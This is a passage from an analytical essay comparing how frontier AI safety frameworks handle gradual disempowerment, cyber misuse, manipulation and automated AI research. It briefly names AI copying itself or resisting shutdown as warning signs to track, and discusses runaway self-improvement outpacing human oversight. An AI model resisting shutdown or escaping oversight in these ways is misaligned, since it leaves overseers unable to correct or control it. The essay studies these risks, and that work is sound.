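The loop could also break, because people who notice they are losing influence may organize to defend it. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse.

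*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Both could be true in a rich and populous society whose old institutions were still formally in charge. The imaginary parliament might keep its legal right to switch off the AI systems that run the tax office, the hospitals and the courts. But it could hardly use that right if nobody remembered how to do the work and switching them off would eliminate most of the state's income overnight.

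Dependence on this scale would be frightening, but the loss would not necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself cautions that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. A country that had forgotten how to process tax returns could presumably relearn within a few years, as long as the AI systems and their owners didn't prevent it. The step from dependence to permanent loss is the least certain part of the argument, but it is what would turn a serious social problem into an existential catastrophe. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, takes the risk seriously but notes disagreement about how serious it is and uncertainty about what anyone could do.

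### How a model could pass every threshold

Suppose a model is excellent at office work but poor at laboratory science, hacking and AI research. It gives a would-be poisoner no useful help and fails to break into the test network, and testers find no sign that it would sabotage its users' work. It therefore reaches none of the capability thresholds, and under Google's framework the developer could treat its risk as acceptable for release.

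Fifty thousand companies and several tax offices then start using it to keep accounts, answer letters and decide routine claims. No one misuses the model, so the developer's monitoring finds no misuse. Each customer saves money, and most of their clients get faster service. Yet by doing what its customers asked, the model has contributed to gradual disempowerment: it has reduced the need for human workers, shifted tax revenue away from wages and left fewer officials who understand how claims work.

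The model's obedience matters because much AI safety work aims to prevent disobedience. 80,000 Hours says people might hand over control of the economy and politics even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming or seeking power, though critics dispute whether well-aligned models would let this happen.

This kind of harm is hard to place in surveys of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and personal autonomy under systemic risks. If a society lost control through AI systems that were working properly, the harm would belong partly in both categories.

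*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a broader approach and includes the gradual growth of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence among the ways people could lose control. But the office model would show none of the warning signs the paper suggests tracking, such as copying itself or resisting being shut down.

The office model could probably start gradual disempowerment but not complete it. Full disempowerment requires AI that competes with people in nearly every role, and such AI would almost certainly also be good at finding software flaws and doing AI research. So the models that mattered most would cross some thresholds after all.

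This would not solve the problem, because the safeguards that would follow from it are meant for other dangers. OpenAI's detectors for Astra may stop an intruder, but they do not prevent a company from giving Astra the work of its junior programmers.

### Small harms that add up to a collapse

In the philosophy paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples civilization, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

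Her example of a decisive risk is a well-known thought experiment about an AI system far more capable than humans. Its owners tell it to make paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. Frontier safety frameworks are better suited to decisive risks, because testers can check whether a single model has the skills to cause such an event.

To illustrate accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and forged videos and misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments use AI for mass surveillance, while criminals break into household devices to steal people's identities. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot as the systems they rely on fail. Years of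 disinformation have left the public divided and distrustful, which makes order harder to restore. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A society with less unemployment and more trust might have repaired its power grids and recovered. The social harms in the story therefore help make the cyberattack catastrophic, just as the electricity company that had replaced its engineers would suffer more from an attack.

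The story illustrates a possible mechanism without showing that it is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that the world is now much more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world economy recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that such crises become permanent.

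Kasirzadeh's scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment in a way that matters for frontier safety frameworks, because it ends in a collapse that needs a shock to set it off. Safeguards against hacking could prevent that particular shock, although society would remain fragile and a different shock might still occur. Gradual disempowerment needs no attack, and people might stay prosperous throughout.

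Drago and Laine expect another outcome, in which the people and organizations that control AI keep their power, at least for a while, and almost everyone else loses it. They do not think this is inevitable, and they recommend protecting the world against AI-enabled catastrophes, spreading AI's benefits widely and strengthening democratic institutions.

Of these writers, Kasirzadeh criticizes separate evaluation most directly. She calls the division between social and existential risks "epistemically unsound", meaning that it is a bad guide to what is happening. She also warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which frameworks each cover their own subject while harms build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. One of her examples is Anthropic's original 2023 framework, which dealt with catastrophic risks while other frameworks dealt with social ones.

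### A shared cause does not make a shared test

If Kulveit and colleagues are even roughly right, it is hard to maintain that safety risks and societal harms have separate causes. The same general ability to do many kinds of intellectual work well underlies both. A model that can read a large program and find its weak points can help an intruder, and it can also take over a programmer's job. Kasirzadeh's scenario challenges the claim in another way, because in it one kind of harm makes the other worse.

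But a shared cause doesn't settle how to measure the harms or respond to them. Alcohol causes both liver disease and car crashes, yet they need different tests. Doctors look for liver disease with blood tests, and the police look for drunk drivers with breathalysers. A ban on drunk driving prevents crashes but does little for liver disease, while a higher tax on alcohol reduces both harms because people drink less.

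Safety and societal impact can therefore still be measured separately. The office model passed every safety test and still contributed to disempowerment, which is a reason to add a different kind of test and not to infer from good safety grades that a model's societal impact will be harmless.

It isn't clear what the additional tests would look like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human influence from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that any score depends on which forms of influence the assessor thinks are important and whose interests they represent. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is distributed, so a country could score well because a few of its citizens had a great deal of power. The paper separates people's current influence from the chance that they will lose it permanently, so a country might score well on the first while moving quickly towards permanent loss. A laboratory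 test of a model could not measure either people's current influence or their chance of losing it.

Conversations with models may offer an earlier sign of trouble. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at disempowerment in the real use of language models, which it calls situational because it concerns particular people and circumstances. It might occur, for instance, if the work people produced with AI consistently reflected different values from the work they produced without it. If people using AI were also more efficient, they could outcompete others, and a growing share of the economy's output would drift away from what people value. But the paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything in a single exchange, so even good data on conversations would measure only one possible contribution to it.

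Kasirzadeh's own proposal also keeps the measurements separate. She wants a network of bodies that each monitor part of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI. This arrangement would make harms less likely to go unnoticed between frameworks, without requiring a single test for everything.

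Whether developers can make decisions about safety and societal impact separately is harder to judge. Some decisions are like the ban on drunk driving. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents makes misuse harder and has almost no effect on employment, so a company can reasonably base that decision on the safety assessment alone. Decisions about how capable a model to build, and how soon to release it, are more like the tax on alcohol. They affect the shared cause, so a company that considers only weapons and hacking when it makes them ignores much of their effect.

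This gives a company a reason to consider disempowerment, but it doesn't show that holding back a model would help. Customers who can't get one company's model can buy a rival's, because of the same competition that makes gradual disempowerment so hard to stop. The argument is stronger against governments that ignore societal impact in decisions about the whole industry than against a single company that ignores it in a release decision. Anthropic already reasons this way about safety when it recommends stricter measures only for the industry as a whole.

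## The case that risk depends on deployment, even for dangerous capabilities

Critics who warn of gradual disempowerment don't dispute the tests for hacking and weapons skills, but they say the tests cover too little. Other critics argue that a developer can't measure even the danger of cyberattacks by studying its model in isolation, because the damage depends on who uses the model's hacking skill, what software the victims run and how fast they repair it. Researchers call this approach sociotechnical because it treats an AI system as technology plus the people and institutions around it.

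### How the view developed

In the late 2010s, people who wrote about the dangers of AI usually sorted them into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Their counterexample is the railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, their timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped cause and spread the First World War.

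They proposed adding a "structural perspective" on how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology. One can apply it by asking whether a risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, better engineers or stricter punishments won't reduce it much.

This perspective also helps explain ordinary accidents. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but a test of how well it detected people would have missed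 the problem.

Later writers turned the perspective into a category, and lists of AI risks now often include "structural risk" alongside misuse and accidents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) links the term to risks that arise mainly through feedback loops and cascades. Treating structural risk as a separate category obscures its overlap with the others. The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause, so it belongs in both categories, whereas the translators' loss of work is purely structural.

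In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied similar ideas to testing. They proposed evaluating three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, testers would first measure how often a model produces false statements. They would then study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the readers are and whether the app labels its output. Finally, they would look at the effect on public trust, which depends partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and reliable newspapers. Weidinger and colleagues took the idea from safety engineering, where checking each component separately works poorly once software and people interact freely. They called capability testing "critical, but insufficient", and found few evaluations of the other two layers among those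 they knew of in October 2023.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into two parts instead of three. The first covers seven things that testers can examine in a system with no particular use yet, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The second covers five that need a social setting, including labour and the concentration of authority. Each of the seven connects to at least one of the five, but none is a skill at hacking or making weapons, so the paper supports the sociotechnical view of dangerous capabilities only by analogy.

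The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the risk of misuse depends on how a model is deployed. The text of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, is ordinary. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that most questions an attacker would ask when making a biological weapon concern general biology, and that the attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow cells and spread the result.

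Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, in email scanners for example. Because people can always misuse a model, they wanted developers to stop asking whether misuse is possible and to use the tests as early warnings of what attackers will soon be able to do. They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed measuring the balance between attackers and defenders in each field instead of attackers' skills alone.

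Safety engineers already judge the risk of other machines by how they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, and calls this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", meaning it covers what a model might do in any setting.

### One model, three users

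Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the deployment setting can matter. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it was the first model to complete both of the simulated cyberattacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Anthropic gave it to about 50 partner organizations in April 2026 so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable tool.

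The first user is a maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of software, often as a volunteer. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it. A capability test can show that a model finds such flaws, but not whether anyone has time to repair them. Many maintainers don't have time, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

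By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. By November 2, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 reports and 629 fixes. The share with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Outside experts had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before Anthropic sent them, so some of the flaws may not be real, and Anthropic says that it probably misses some fixes. The security specialist Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs in May strange and complained that Anthropic had published too little detail for anyone to check. But another of Anthropic's figures supports the same conclusion. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, made more repairs, patching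 over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers.

The second user is an attacker, who may make the same request as the maintainer, to find the flaws in some code. Testers can show that the model will find the flaws and write a program to exploit them, but they can't tell from this whether the attacker will get access to the model, or whether another model would have done just as well. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It verifies who professionals are, then lifts some of the restrictions for them. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point, because the information that separates the maintainer from the attacker comes from outside the conversation.

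The third case is a country that is slow to install patches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 10,000 servers running the same library when its maintainer releases a patch. Administrators update half of the remaining unpatched servers every 5 days in one country and every 50 days in the other. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. They need 30 days to build an attack without AI and 5 days with the model.

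| Servers still open when the attack is ready | Fast-patching country | Slow-patching country |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model (day 30) | 160 | 6,600 |
| With the model (day 5) | 5,000 | 9,300 |
| Added by the model | 4,840 | 2,700 |

The slow country is in more danger with or without the model, but the model adds more danger in the fast one, where quick patching used to be enough. Developers use frontier safety frameworks to assess how much a model adds to existing risk, so they would worry more about the fast country. An aid agency concerned with total damage would start with the slow one. Neither could choose between the countries using a hacking test, because the model has the same skill in both.

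Slow patching has causes that no AI developer controls. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, observes that operators in energy, water and healthcare have the strongest short-term reasons to keep their systems connected, because doing so is cheap and efficient. They postpone work on resilience because its value is nearly impossible to estimate until something goes wrong. The entrepreneur Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects that stronger security at the top of the software industry will take years to reach everyone else.

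### What the frameworks concede about other developers

The setting includes the other companies that build frontier models, as well as society's defences. Developers largely agree with their critics on this. Anthropic writes in its policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. It adds that if one company paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe, with the least careful companies setting the pace.

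Google calls the safety of frontier models a global public good. It says some of its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. Otherwise, attackers can use the least protected model.

Considering the setting a model would enter can give a company a reason to release it, although the sociotechnical view is usually an argument for looking at more dangers. Once a model has crossed a threshold for misuse, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are about as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing another probably adds little risk.

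### What defenders of capability thresholds can reply

The frameworks already take the setting into account in several places. A threat model specifies an attacker and a target. Google's decision about a model above a misuse threshold also depends on how widely the company will release it and on the record of similar incidents. Anthropic describes the entries in its table as "capability *or usage*" thresholds. Its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive assets the system can reach. The same model could therefore be below that threshold at a translation agency and above it inside an AI company.

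This answers the charge that developers look only at the model, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Both companies mostly describe their own customers, monitoring and security. They say far less about conditions elsewhere, such as how quickly hospitals install patches.

A better reply is that a low test result is informative almost everywhere. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, because such a model should lack the skills to contribute much to a severe harm. If a model can't find flaws even in old, badly written programs, how slowly a country patches its software makes little difference. High scores are harder to interpret because the risk they imply depends on the attackers and the defences.

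However, the margin has to be wide. A model that fell just short of OpenAI's "High" level for hacking, because it failed against reasonably well-defended targets, might still break into the network of a rural clinic running ten-year-old software. The reply also works only for rare skills. Every model can write a convincing email, so no realistic limit on capabilities would rule out phishing.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's title overstates their case. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The developer and the browser were largely the same, and the main change was the model. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had judged that openly available models added little risk through automated flaw-finding. In *Do AI Risks Require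 Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the same institute, they accept that language models bring real improvements, but note that older automated tools were already far better than people at finding flaws, and that defenders adapted to those tools.

O'Keefe (2024) had taken a middle position soon after the original essay. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, he argued that some measures work best on the model and others on the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. In a second post, he argued that giving everyone a technology that favours defence can still increase risk. This could happen in the case of the slow-patching country, if most of the world uses a model to repair its software and the rest doesn't get round to it.

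The distinction safety engineers draw between hazard and risk settles much of this dispute. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the risk it poses depends on the circumstances around it. Chin classes a model's dangerous capabilities as hazards because the same biological knowledge can be used to develop medicines or weapons. He considers the route from such knowledge to a chemical or biological attack fairly direct, so a capability test comes closer to measuring the risk of such an attack than the risk of hacking, which depends more on the victims. A capability threshold is therefore a good way to decide which models need a risk assessment, but a poor substitute for the assessment.

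### Defences against AI and the effects of AI

The sociotechnical view thus allows testers to measure a model's skills separately. Weidinger and colleagues want testers to work on all three layers at once, with different methods, and then combine the results. They reject the idea that the first layer alone can show whether a system is safe.

Society's defences against a model differ from the model's effects on society, so safety teams can study the defences without also studying jobs and public opinion. For example, a company could find out how fast hospitals patch their software without learning anything about unemployment.

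A critic who denies that the two kinds of harm have separate causes has to show that AI's societal effects weaken defences against misuse, or that both kinds of harm have a common source. Narayanan and Kapoor offer little support for this. Their 2026 essay argues that the danger of misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, whereas effects on jobs depend on how slowly organizations adopt new technology, and attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganize. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer more support for a common source, because competition can push one firm to replace its workers and another to switch off an emergency brake.

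The overloaded maintainers are a small example of a societal effect that weakens a defence. Flaw-finding models have produced more reports than the maintainers can handle, and their lack of time is now one reason known flaws stay open. An economist might record this as a change in working conditions and a security team as a delay in patching. It's evidence that safety risks and societal effects don't have separate causes in this one field, though it doesn't show that AI's wider effects on employment make cyberattacks worse.

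On this view, a release decision can't rest on capability scores alone, but it could rest on a safety assessment that covers attackers, defences and rival models, even if it leaves out unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor would put less weight on the release decision. They estimate that restricting access gains at most a few months before similar capabilities become widely available, and they would rather governments spend money protecting schools, hospitals and power grids. The value of those months depends on how defenders use them. Between May and November, maintainers fixed more than 500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, while Anthropic reported nearly 3,500 more.

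## Manipulation and automated AI research as risks of both kinds

AI companies do not consistently sort risks by the kind of harm. A model that could swing an election would damage public opinion and political institutions, so by that standard the risk would count as societal impact. But OpenAI graded its models for this risk, stopped, and later returned to it in a document it wrote to meet legal requirements. Google introduced a threshold for it five months after OpenAI had dropped its own. By contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat automated AI research as a safety risk, but Anthropic and Google do so partly for political reasons, and all three can measure it by what happens once people use a model.

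### How OpenAI added persuasion and removed it

The first version of OpenAI's framework (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Changing someone's mind usually takes a skilled person considerable effort, in a long conversation or a polished podcast, and OpenAI worried that a model could do it equally well at almost no cost. The framework set four levels of persuasion risk.

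| Level | What the model can do | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | It would greatly help biased journalists, campaigns and scammers |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
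| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. So for sixteen months, this rule could have kept a model off the market because of its likely effect on elections.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, has no such rule. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the challenges persuasion raises "require solutions at a systemic or societal level." It also left persuasion out of its Research Categories, which include nuclear weapons. OpenAI now bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content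 came from.

The need for societal solutions doesn't fully explain this decision, because OpenAI also wants societal solutions to the risks it kept. Under the framework, OpenAI should contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model becomes Critical for biology. For hacking, the recommended steps include work on cyberdefence policy. The definition of severe harm, which is based on deaths and dollars, explains more of the decision. It tends to leave out a manipulated election, which may kill nobody and has no obvious price, and it also tends to leave out gradual disempowerment. OpenAI cited no evidence that models had become less persuasive.

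In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the update for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk of persuasion while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or in authoritarian states.

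An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than weapons or cyberattacks. Radsch's objection partly supports his view. If the danger depends on whether a model is talking to a lonely teenager or a sceptical economist, laboratory tests measure it less well, and monitoring real conversations may reveal more.

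But having both good and harmful uses doesn't distinguish persuasion from hacking. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories, and Mozilla used a model with strong hacking skills to repair Firefox. Monitoring also depends on people wanting to undo the damage once someone discovers it, and voters whom a campaign has thoroughly persuaded may not think there is any damage.

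### Google's threshold and OpenAI's second list

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if, when interacting with people in high-stakes situations, it can "systematically and substantially" change their beliefs and behaviour enough that severe harm could reasonably result.

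Google calls this threshold exploratory and expects it may change a lot. Like OpenAI, it thinks society can do much to defend itself, and it adds that the harm would develop more slowly than other harms. It concluded from this that the most expensive protections against theft of the model weren't worth the damage to innovation, but it kept the threshold.

Google also tests for manipulation before release, despite the difficulty that the anonymous researcher described. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to manipulation, more than to either weapons or hacking. It is unclear whether such tests predict changes in people's real opinions.

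OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than evaluating models beforehand.

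OpenAI includes manipulation in the framework it designed for regulators but not in the one it designed for itself. The regulatory framework has a lower bar for severe harm, with examples of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But a manipulated election wouldn't obviously meet those figures either, so the law is a more likely explanation than the lower bar. The legal list also includes nuclear weapons and loss of control, which OpenAI's own framework mostly leaves in its Research Categories.

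Neither company covers every way a model could change the result of a vote. A foreign intelligence agency could use a model to hold long conversations with undecided voters before a referendum and shift 2% of the vote. A slight lean in the same model's answers could also shift 2% without any campaign, if millions of undecided voters asked it for advice. Google's category concerns misuse, so it covers the agency's campaign but not the slanted advice. OpenAI's definition probably has the same effect, because it refers to "strategic distortion" of behaviour. The effect on the referendum is the same in both cases, so even within manipulation the companies decide what to cover by how the harm comes about.

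### Three thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. If each improved system speeds up the next improvement, which is called recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for the people responsible for checking it. In 2023, OpenAI treated automated AI research as part of model autonomy. One way for a model to be rated Critical was to do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power.

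Each company now has a threshold for replacing researchers and another for speeding up progress.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |
| Google | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | People have used a model to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |
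| OpenAI (Critical) | A model works as a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High. A model reaches it when it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to what they had in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

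The speed thresholds differ greatly. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, in four weeks, which implies that it would have taken about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Google gives no number.

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so a company would have to achieve roughly that in one year. The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

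Since July, Anthropic has also made clear that the threshold is crossed only if progress itself speeds up. Suppose researchers have run out of easy ideas and would now make progress at half their old pace, but AI tools restore that pace. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools, yet Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue as before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend isn't a sign of that.

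Anthropic's threshold formally applies to research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security "and/or" cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics and weapons, although for now the company evaluates only AI research. Because of the "and/or", the threshold would cover AI giving one country cheap fusion power ten years before everyone else, which could upset the balance of power without any misuse or malfunction. Google has a partly similar concern, that the theft of a model that accelerates AI research could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. OpenAI's reasons are narrower and concern whether people can still oversee and control AI systems.

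The safeguards that Anthropic recommends for this threshold don't fully match its wording. They are meant to prevent theft, to stop anyone, including the company's chief executive, from using its models to cause a catastrophe, and to ensure that the models have no dangerous goals. They would do little about a company or country that became too powerful by lawfully using well-behaved models.

### Measuring a model by what people do with it

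A model crosses Google's acceleration threshold only if someone has already used it to speed up AI development, so testing the model on its own cannot show that it has crossed the threshold. Google expects the acceleration to come from models built into researchers' workflows. The same model might therefore cross the threshold at Google but not at a university with little computing power.

For most dangers, Google can't rely on its own experience, because attackers may work much harder than its testers to draw out a skill. But it allows itself to use evidence of its own progress in AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that research than it does.

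To apply such a threshold, a company has to compare the period before people used AI with the period after, then estimate how much of the change would have happened anyway, perhaps because of extra staff or computing power. An economist would use roughly the same method to find out why a city's translators lost their jobs. The answer also tends to come late. OpenAI calls its speed threshold a "lagging indicator", and after three months at the pace it describes, the company would have gone through about three generations of models. Anthropic reduces the delay by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones, but the grade then depends on a forecast.

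### How fast AI research is accelerating

Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

METR found more acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The index they relied on most gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave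 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work.

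Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redaction is awkward because the threshold exists partly to warn the public.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so a small difference in the estimate can determine whether the company has crossed it. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly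 exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, which she interpreted as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. The filing that Zinner describes came out soon afterwards, and in it the company said it had met the threshold.

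A doubling would still be far from the fivefold speed that OpenAI counts as Critical. In November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence about its own progress, the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

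This doesn't show that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Two broader capability indices show no such break. METR's hypothesis for this difference, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, which a measure of prediction wouldn't capture.

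OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Developers can measure loss before anyone uses a model, so such limits would keep safety testing separate from the effects of use. But they would be less closely tied to what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool.

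### What decides where a risk goes

A defender of separate evaluation could call both categories exceptions. Google's threshold for manipulation covers only misuse, which safety teams already handle. Automated AI research is on the lists because it could bring on the other dangers too quickly for anyone to respond, a reason Anthropic itself gives. Any political effects would then accompany a risk that already belonged on the list.

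This works for OpenAI's research threshold, because all of it concerns oversight. It works less well for Anthropic's, because disrupting the balance of power is enough by itself to bring a field of research within its scope. It hardly works for manipulation, where the damage to elections and public opinion is the harm itself. OpenAI and Google put manipulation in different places, so the kind of harm does not decide where a risk is placed.

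Testability explains more of the pattern. It was the anonymous researcher's main point in OpenAI's defence, and it fits OpenAI's preference for monitoring. But Anthropic has kept its research threshold, with two revisions since February, despite admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and unsuitable questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are becoming harder to measure. Companies evidently accept rough measurements when they consider a danger sudden and severe enough. The law can also put a risk on a list when a company's own criteria would leave it off.

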